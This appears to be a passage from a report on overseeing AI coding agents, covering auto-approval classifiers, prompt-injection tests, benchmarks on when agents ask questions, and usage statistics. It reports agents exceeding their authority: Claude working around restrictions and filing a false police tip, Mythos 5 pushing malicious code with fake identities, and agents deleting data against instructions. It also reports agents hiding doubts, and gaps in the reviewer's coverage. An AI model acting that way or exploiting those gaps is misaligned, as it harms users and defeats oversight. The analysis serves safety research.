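| Auto mode: artificial attacks | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 12% missed, later 7% |
| Auto mode: hidden instructions, 720 attempts | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | None succeeded |
| Auto mode: 253 actions after ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% of dangerous actions missed |
| Auto-review: artificial overreach | OpenAI | 9.7% missed |
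| Auto-review: hidden instructions | OpenAI | 0.7% missed |

Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test. It describes Apollo's work as a two-week pilot and doesn't say who paid for it. Anthropic published both sets of results.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed isn't included. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

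An agent may also get more than one try. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, and its mistakes on three attempts are unrelated, there is a 43% chance that at least one attempt gets through before the third block. The real figure is probably lower, since the agent has instructions not to work around a block and the classifier may refuse similar actions for the same reason. But the catch rate for single actions still overstates how safe the system is against an agent that keeps trying.

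Apollo's test is useful because it measured whether an improvement carried over to new cases. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic then supplied the classifier with more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Those changes would reduce a 12% miss rate to just under 8%. The published 7% combines the separate set with the attacks that Anthropic had studied, so it probably slightly understates the miss rate for new attacks.

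### Why none of 720 attempts succeeded

Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make the agent harm its user. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This comparison is better evidence about the underlying models than about the software reviewers. With all checks off, attacks succeeded against the Claude models 0.09% of the time on average. If each of three models faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, the rate was 19.03%. Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is much clearer evidence that a reviewer had an effect.

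Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the sample look larger than it is. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would rule out a true rate above about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of a scenario tend to have the same result, the sample is closer to 72 attempts, and the limit rises to about 4%. Anthropic also notes that the test left out safeguards built into both companies' browser tools, and that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared.

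### Ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues' test is closest to the disk-space example. They wrote 128 requests for software infrastructure work in which the goal was clear, but the user hadn't specified exactly what the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review and reverse them with version control. But some files control systems outside the folder, and restoring the file doesn't necessarily undo the effects there. For clean-up tasks, where agents often edited files when the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the miss rate reached 92.9%.

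Among the other 160 actions, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's lower rates, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. Everyday requests are presumably clearer, though "free some disk space" is an ordinary request and is ambiguous in the way they studied. Their study also dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed the default model and added rules, including several about deletion. Repeating the test would be the best way to find out whether those changes helped.

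In OpenAI's own tests of actions prompted by hidden instructions, Auto-review blocked 99.3% of those that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the additional misses were mostly actions the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those ratings. Vaughan writes that the reviewer catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour, but that figure comes from a test that counted a whole session as caught if the reviewer rejected any single action in it, so it isn't the share of harmful actions blocked.

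### Three blocked actions at Anthropic

Anthropic has also described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

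Unlike the mistake about the backup volume, each of these was visible from the user's request and the agent's command. Anthropic chose the examples, so they show that the classifier can prevent serious damage but not how often it does.

### Is this oversight?

A software reviewer's clearest advantage is that it doesn't get tired. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length. Auto mode also lets work continue when nobody is available. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. With manual approval, the agent might have spent most of the night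 waiting for an answer.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts push people to remove the sandbox, write broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. For those users, a reviewer that misses some dangerous actions is a clear improvement. Anthropic accepts that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". This was less of a concern when users had to turn auto mode on. As a default, auto mode also replaces the prompts for careful people who never changed their settings.

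One objection is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. Claude Code normally uses a Claude model to review a Claude model, and Codex uses one Codex agent to review another. OpenAI replies that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the reviewer also helps. But both models may still lack the same fact. If nobody has labelled the volume as a backup, both may conclude that it is unused. An engineer might make the same mistake, but can ask a colleague. It would be useful to test whether a reviewer from a different developer catches more of an agent's mistakes, but neither company has reported doing so.

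The reviewer also has to guess what the user wants, which a user reading the request already knows. This seems to be the best argument for keeping people involved, since most of Anthropic's own misses were errors about consent. Requiring the user to name the exact action reduces the guessing but also leads to more blocks. Asking the user a short question would often work better, if the system saves these questions for actions that matter.

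Automatic approval also raises a problem of accountability, because when a software reviewer approves deleting a volume, no person has decided that this volume should go. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair to someone who chose auto mode and understands its limits, but less fair to someone who started a session with the default settings. Defenders of automatic approval can reply that a person's name on an approval they didn't read provides little accountability either. A company could instead make a named person responsible for the reviewer's settings and for investigating its mistakes. That person would be accountable for the system, though not for the particular deletion.

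Users may also not realise that project edits in Claude Code and sandboxed actions in Codex mostly skip the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Both companies state these limits openly, but many people who get a feature by default won't read its documentation. Willison would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This is good advice whoever reviews the actions, because if an agent's account can't delete backups, protecting them doesn't depend on anyone noticing the request.

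A software reviewer is therefore a useful safeguard, but it counts as human oversight only to the extent that people set its limits, check its mistakes and decide the most important cases themselves. Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. Kunsman personally checks each tool call when a session touches production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

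The engineer with the full disk can similarly add a rule that requires a prompt before any command to delete a storage volume. Claude Code still shows that prompt in auto mode. The rule won't catch a deletion made from inside a Python program, so the classifier will be the only check there unless the storage provider also asks for confirmation.

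## Do agents stop and ask when they should? Tests and incidents

If a standing rule and the software reviewer both miss the deletion of the backup volume, the agent can still stop and ask the engineer whether anything depends on the volume. This self-declared trigger works only if the agent notices that it lacks information, realises that a person has it, and asks before acting. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents do this by giving them tasks with missing information.

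### Needed and needless questions

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 programming tasks, which left 1,131 gaps in total. Half the tasks were code repairs and half were database queries. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions through a tool, and a language model supplied the missing fact if the question matched a gap. The table shows the share of gaps each model asked about and the share of its questions that matched no gap.

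| Model | Queries: needed questions asked | Queries: needless questions | Repairs: needed questions asked | Repairs: needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 44.7% | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 45.7% | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 64.4% | 36.2% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 45.7% | 34.6% | 73.7% |

The models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts in advance, but only 1% to 39% when they had to ask for missing ones. One missed gap is enough to fail a task, so even the best rate in the table isn't very good. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each gap will ask about all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time.

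The rates of needless questions are probably a little too high, because the researchers counted even sensible questions as needless if they weren't on their list. But an engineer who finds that half of an agent's questions are pointless will soon start skimming them.

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

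Most gaps also came to light only during the work. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before starting, or an engineer who approves its plan at that point, will therefore miss many gaps. But an agent that waits may do damage before it asks, such as deleting a volume. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 study of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

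*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which the agent needs to ask for approval as well as information. Its 516 tasks use simulated versions of everyday apps. In one, a user's brother sends money for shopping, but the amount doesn't match the price of the items he wants, so the agent should check before ordering. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, asked everything it needed to and finished correctly in 48.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 41.8%, and finished 78.1% correctly when it had the answers in advance.

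Agents asked all the needed questions on the tasks they completed, but only 37% to 40% of them on the tasks they failed. Needless questions made up 9% to 20% of what they asked on completed tasks and 53% to 60% on failed ones. Asking more often doesn't help much by itself, since some agents that asked more questions did worse.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps found. The model asked more of the needed questions and fewer needless ones, and training on database queries also helped with code repairs. With these rewards, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful, even without the bonus. That threshold seems too low when an overloaded engineer has to answer, but a developer could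 raise it by increasing the penalty.

### Agents ask when they are stuck

An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it can't continue, and much less reason when it can finish the job but might be breaking a rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these situations by removing different information from the same 48 tasks. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

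| What the agent wasn't told | Runs in which it asked | Tasks completed | Runs that respected the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Which sources or tools to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The restrictions | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience, because the agents hadn't been told the restrictions. But some of the restrictions covered things that a careful employee would ask about anyway. In one set of runs, an agent creating a storage bucket read the account's root credentials all three times when it hadn't been told the restriction, and none of the three times when it had.

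This is a serious limitation of self-declared triggers. The agent that deletes the backups has no information about the rule that protects them, and the deletion runs without problems, so nothing prompts it to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering every question the agents asked would have raised compliance with the missing restrictions only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

The harness also affects how often agents ask. Across all the unclear tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A company that wants its agents to ask more may therefore be able to change the harness and keep the same model.

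### Newer models notice more, if there is something to notice

The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, do much better when the search results show that a request is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched her name. The study varied how much the search revealed about the second reservation and counted how often the agent went ahead.

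| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Given only a count, the newest models always looked up the second reservation and then never guessed which one to cancel. This is a big improvement on the earlier agents, more than half of which usually went ahead. But with no sign of a second reservation, the newest models were as confident as the old ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this. If everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it must act before asking its first question equally often in both. For example, "unattached, two terabytes" describes an abandoned volume and a backup equally well, so an agent with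 only that description can ask about both or neither, but not only about the backup.

Users can sometimes help by stating what they assume. When asked to delete a folder that the search result showed held one item, earlier agents that normally carried out such requests deleted it 67% of the time. This fell to 28% when the user added that the folder was empty, apparently because the agents checked the claim against the record. An engineer could likewise write "delete the volume, which holds no backups". Stating assumptions about other records is less safe. When users said that only one reservation existed, agents went ahead more often, even though the count showed two.

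### Why stated confidence is a weak signal

A company could instead have the agent state its confidence and send low-confidence actions to a person. This works only if the stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success.

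Suppose an agent with those averages proposes 100 actions, and the company asks a person whenever confidence is below 70%:

| Stated confidence | Actions | Correct | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 (36%) | No |
| 64% | 50 | 4 (8%) | Yes |

The rule lets 50 actions run without review, and 32 of them are wrong. The agent's confidence is still somewhat informative, since the actions it rates at 90% are right more than four times as often as those it rates at 64%. With records of past outcomes, the company could treat "90%" as 36% and send those actions to a person too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports much the same result from its own tests, where stated confidence was useful for ranking actions but consistently higher than the success rate.

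The kind of tool an agent uses also affects its confidence. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web search makes agents more overconfident, while running code makes them less so, probably because code either works or fails visibly. An agent that reads a storage provider's help pages before deleting a volume might therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Several methods can make an agent's confidence a better guide to whether it will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues got the best match between confidence and success by telling the agent to look for bugs in its work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate model that predicts success from the agent's whole run better than existing methods do. Developers can also reward an agent for stating confidence that matches its results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports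 that this worked for small models in text games, but mostly taught them to predict which tasks they would fail, rather than which attempts at a task would fail. An approval gate needs predictions about individual attempts, because the engineer has to decide whether to delete this particular volume.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent could break restrictions, because its confidence is usually about finishing the task. In AM-Bench, an agent that hadn't been told the restrictions could correctly report a 77.5% chance of completing the task and still break them about 95% of the time. This is a good argument for Sato's rule that high confidence must not cancel certain stops.

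### When agents should have stopped

The same problems have turned up outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a restriction, and getting around the limits of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company says the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

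One case involved no obstacle. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the tip. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Nothing suggests that the agent had any doubt to declare, but a gate that held every form addressed to an outside organisation would have stopped the tip anyway.

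In the most serious attempt, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. This happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

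Human review stopped the code. The maintainer refused to approve it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases because it rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". That vigilance came from people who weren't overseeing the test. AISI's staff found out on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and they shut down the runs within about an hour.

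Human review worked in this case. The maintainer did much better than Anthropic's paid testers, perhaps because maintainers know their own project, have to live with what they approve, and have good reason to distrust code from strangers. An engineer reviewing a familiar agent's request has less reason to be suspicious. One refusal also doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code.

Nobody had told the agents not to contact real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended limits. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four separate cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to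 Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. An agent can apparently recognise a reason to stop and still carry on, much as Claude did when it submitted work after acknowledging that it was stuck.

Training may be making agents less likely to exceed their authorisation. OpenAI built a test from an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test uses difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards of the released product. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded what it was authorised to do in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, this is OpenAI's own test of a kind of failure it already knew about.

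### An instruction and an enforced gate

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission, but it deleted his live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

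In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, and to wait for her approval before deleting any. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and dropped her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

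Both people had asked for an approval gate, but their request was only a sentence in the agent's input, which the agent could ignore or lose. No other software held the deletions until a person approved them. Replit's remedy is better because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering anything. Anthropic made a similar change after its own security incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for agents trying to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

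Instructions are still worth giving. In AM-Bench, agents with complete information respected the restrictions in 98.7% of runs. Even at that rate, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would have 13 violations a day, which might be tolerable for untidy file names but is far too many for live databases.

An instruction can also make an agent more reluctant to act without making it better at telling when it should. Zhao and colleagues added a line telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search gave a count of two reservations, the share that went ahead fell from 54% to 9%. But most agents also became much less willing to act when only one reservation existed. When the search gave no sign of a second reservation, the line made them about equally reluctant whether there were one or two.

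Changing the lookup worked better. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned that customer first, agents had changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the lookup require the customer's street and return an account only if it matched. As long as the user knew the street and gave it truthfully, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the second customer. Similarly, a storage provider could require the name of the system a volume belongs to before deleting the volume.

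### Telling the user what went wrong

An agent that doesn't stop can at least report what happened. If it couldn't open the backup schedule and deleted the volume anyway, the engineer needs to know while the provider can still restore it. But when Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions, the agents often didn't mention their doubts. Twelve went ahead at least sometimes when the search had counted a second record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about that record in at most half of those runs. The harness already records failed tool calls, so it could add them to the agent's final report automatically, which would be more dependable than another instruction to the agent.

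### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often agents stop, because companies look for harm and rarely publish cases where an agent did the right thing. Anthropic says that most of the reported cases involved persistence, but this doesn't mean that Claude usually works around restrictions, since it may have stopped properly ten or ten thousand times for each reported case.

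In the largest search so far, Anthropic followed up on the four cases of unauthorised access by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. Anthropic also mentions that the models sometimes tried to stop the task during these four incidents. But the search was for incidents, so the results don't show how many times a model noticed that it was on the real internet and stopped before doing any damage.

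Searches also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident, from January. A rise in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are searching harder.

Companies could make these reports much more useful by counting how often agents met a restriction, and how often they then stopped, asked or worked around it. AISI's report comes closer than most because it gives both the number of runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions (ten) and the total number of runs (122). But we can't count the other 112 runs as successful stops, because some of those agents may never have met a restriction.

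## What usage records, surveys and interviews show

Records of ordinary use cover more than incident reports because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Many of the published figures come from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Suppose a group of developers answers 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are for harmful actions, and refuses 300. If they read carefully, they might refuse 90 of the harmful actions and 210 harmless ones they didn't want. If they refuse at random, they would refuse about three harmful actions and 297 harmless ones. They approve 97% of the prompts either way, but they catch 90% of the harmful actions in the first case and about 3% in the second.

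To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which requests were harmful. From the approval rate alone, we can conclude only that users must have approved some harmful requests if more than 3% of all requests were harmful.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. People may have become more careless, newer models may propose fewer unwanted actions, or the two reports may cover different users. Standing rules, at least narrow ones, should have lowered the rate. Once a user permits a routine command in advance, the agent stops asking about it, and the remaining requests are more doubtful on average.

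The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything, but they may be looking for different problems in a plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

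People can object to a plan on the first two grounds, but when they are asked to approve a single command, the main question is risk. A careful developer could therefore reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, so the difference is weak evidence about whether people would notice a dangerous command.

### Ways of avoiding the prompt

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people saw. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. If these are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone with a rule had one that permits nearly anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

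At some time, 62% of users had turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 62% is less informative because it includes both people who clicked once and people who never work with checks. The 25% reflects what people do regularly, although heavy users count for more in it. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where skipping the checks is much less dangerous.

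*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files.

The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but a collection of accidents can't show how much skipping the prompts adds to the risk. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as in Claude Code, about 73 of the 290 accidents would come from those sessions even if skipping made no difference. The reports also cover other products, so the actual count of 80 could be higher or lower than expected. The 31 uninformative prompts are more useful evidence, because in most of those cases a person could have refused but didn't have the facts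 needed to decide. Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment, where people caught far more unsafe requests when the display included the full history.

### Less oversight or a different kind?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) followed how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so these sessions generally had no software reviewer either.

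Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people need to be able to intervene, but requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

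The less favourable interpretation is that people stop checking and interrupt for other reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). The common causes listed don't include preventing a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

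If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent in about three of every 100 turns, compared with fewer than two for new users. Users who make these corrections are supervising the agent, but probably more for the quality of its work than for safety.

Watching an agent also has practical limits. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and Bainbridge's evidence suggests that even motivated people can't watch a quiet display for that long. Some users don't try to, including Kai Zhou, the engineer at Nuro who left an agent running overnight. He told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions going and checks in when he needs to.

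Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so it isn't clear whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt more. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced group, who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February, averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is easier to supervise than most work because people can test it before release.

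People may intervene less because an agent makes fewer mistakes, rather than because they are neglecting to check it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether staff would have noticed a rare harmful action.

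There is some evidence that people reserve their attention for the actions that matter. Before auto mode was available, Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. He still manually reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code. This division of labour is sensible. However, Vorwerck's article is a set of customer stories published by the company selling the product, so it is unlikely to include careless customers.

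### When Claude stops by itself

The February study also found that Claude asked users for clarification more often than they interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Common reasons Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
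| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was to ask for approval. That fits the benchmark results, where agents mostly asked when they couldn't continue and rarely asked when they could finish the job but might be breaking a rule. Anthropic warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. Counting its questions can't settle this, because the count leaves out times when Claude should have asked and didn't.

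The company also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, which developers use to build their own agents. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people seem to be less involved where the work is harder to check. Claude classified the calls and sometimes mislabeled ones with no human involvement as having some, so the true figures are probably lower.

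Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If that is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action and send its reviewers only eight requests per 1,000 calls. This would remove most of the fatigue while keeping a person involved. As with any rule based on irreversibility, the difficulty is identifying which calls are irreversible.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

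Approval rates and interruptions don't directly measure damage. Anthropic tried to measure it by comparing sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

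Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested. There are several possible explanations for the difference besides the software reviewer, although the result looks like strong evidence for the reviewer because it comes from real work.

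The way the safety systems selected sessions could distort the comparison between manual and auto mode. Suppose 100,000 sessions in each mode produce 63 serious accidents. If the systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63 accidents, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because they also react to dangerous actions that the classifier blocked, the rate is 2.4%. The modes would then be equally safe, and the whole gap would come from the flagging. Flagging could also have the opposite effect and hide a larger benefit of auto mode. To rule this out, we would need the number of accidents among all sessions, flagged or not.

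Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose which mode to work in. Gusto engineer Chad Kunsman, for example, checks each tool call when working on production systems. If many people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more harm to production systems even if people review them well. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so this quite likely accounts for some of the gap.

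A person may not have approved a harmful action that occurred in a manual session. Manual mode keeps the broad standing rules that auto mode suspends. If one of those rules allows an action that causes an accident, the accident counts against manual approval even though nobody was asked to approve the action.

The second scale may also favour auto mode. After auto mode blocks an action, the user can often permit it by naming exactly what the agent should do, and the grader would then presumably treat the action as explicitly requested. In manual mode the user clicks "approve", which doesn't seem to count as a request. The grader could therefore count the same mistaken deletion as unrequested harm in manual mode but not in auto mode.

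The gap may still be real. It is in the same direction as in the experiment with paid testers, where the software caught far more of the same commands than the testers did. But that experiment is much better evidence about the reviewers themselves, and the flagged sessions add only modest support.

The change of default could provide a better test. On 14 August, new sessions on some plans started defaulting to auto mode, while it stayed optional for large business customers for a while. Anthropic could compare accident rates across all sessions before and after that date, and use the business customers to check for other changes over the same weeks. Many of the people affected would not have chosen auto mode, so the comparison would depend much less on who prefers which mode.

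### What developers say they do

Usage records can't show what people were thinking when they clicked. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in 25 countries, mostly the United States, in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. Claude Code was the most common tool, used by 79% of respondents.

The researchers asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figures for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so most developers did not report often doing this for all seven.

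Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to review approval requests much more closely than other developers do. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Permission prompts may be harder to judge than code changes. A developer can look at changed code for as long as they like before accepting it. A permission prompt interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet. That effect may never appear in the code. For example, an engineer could check every line of a clean-up script and still approve the separate command that deletes the backups.

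Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt that listed the files and resources an action would affect might also help, though the survey can't show that it would.

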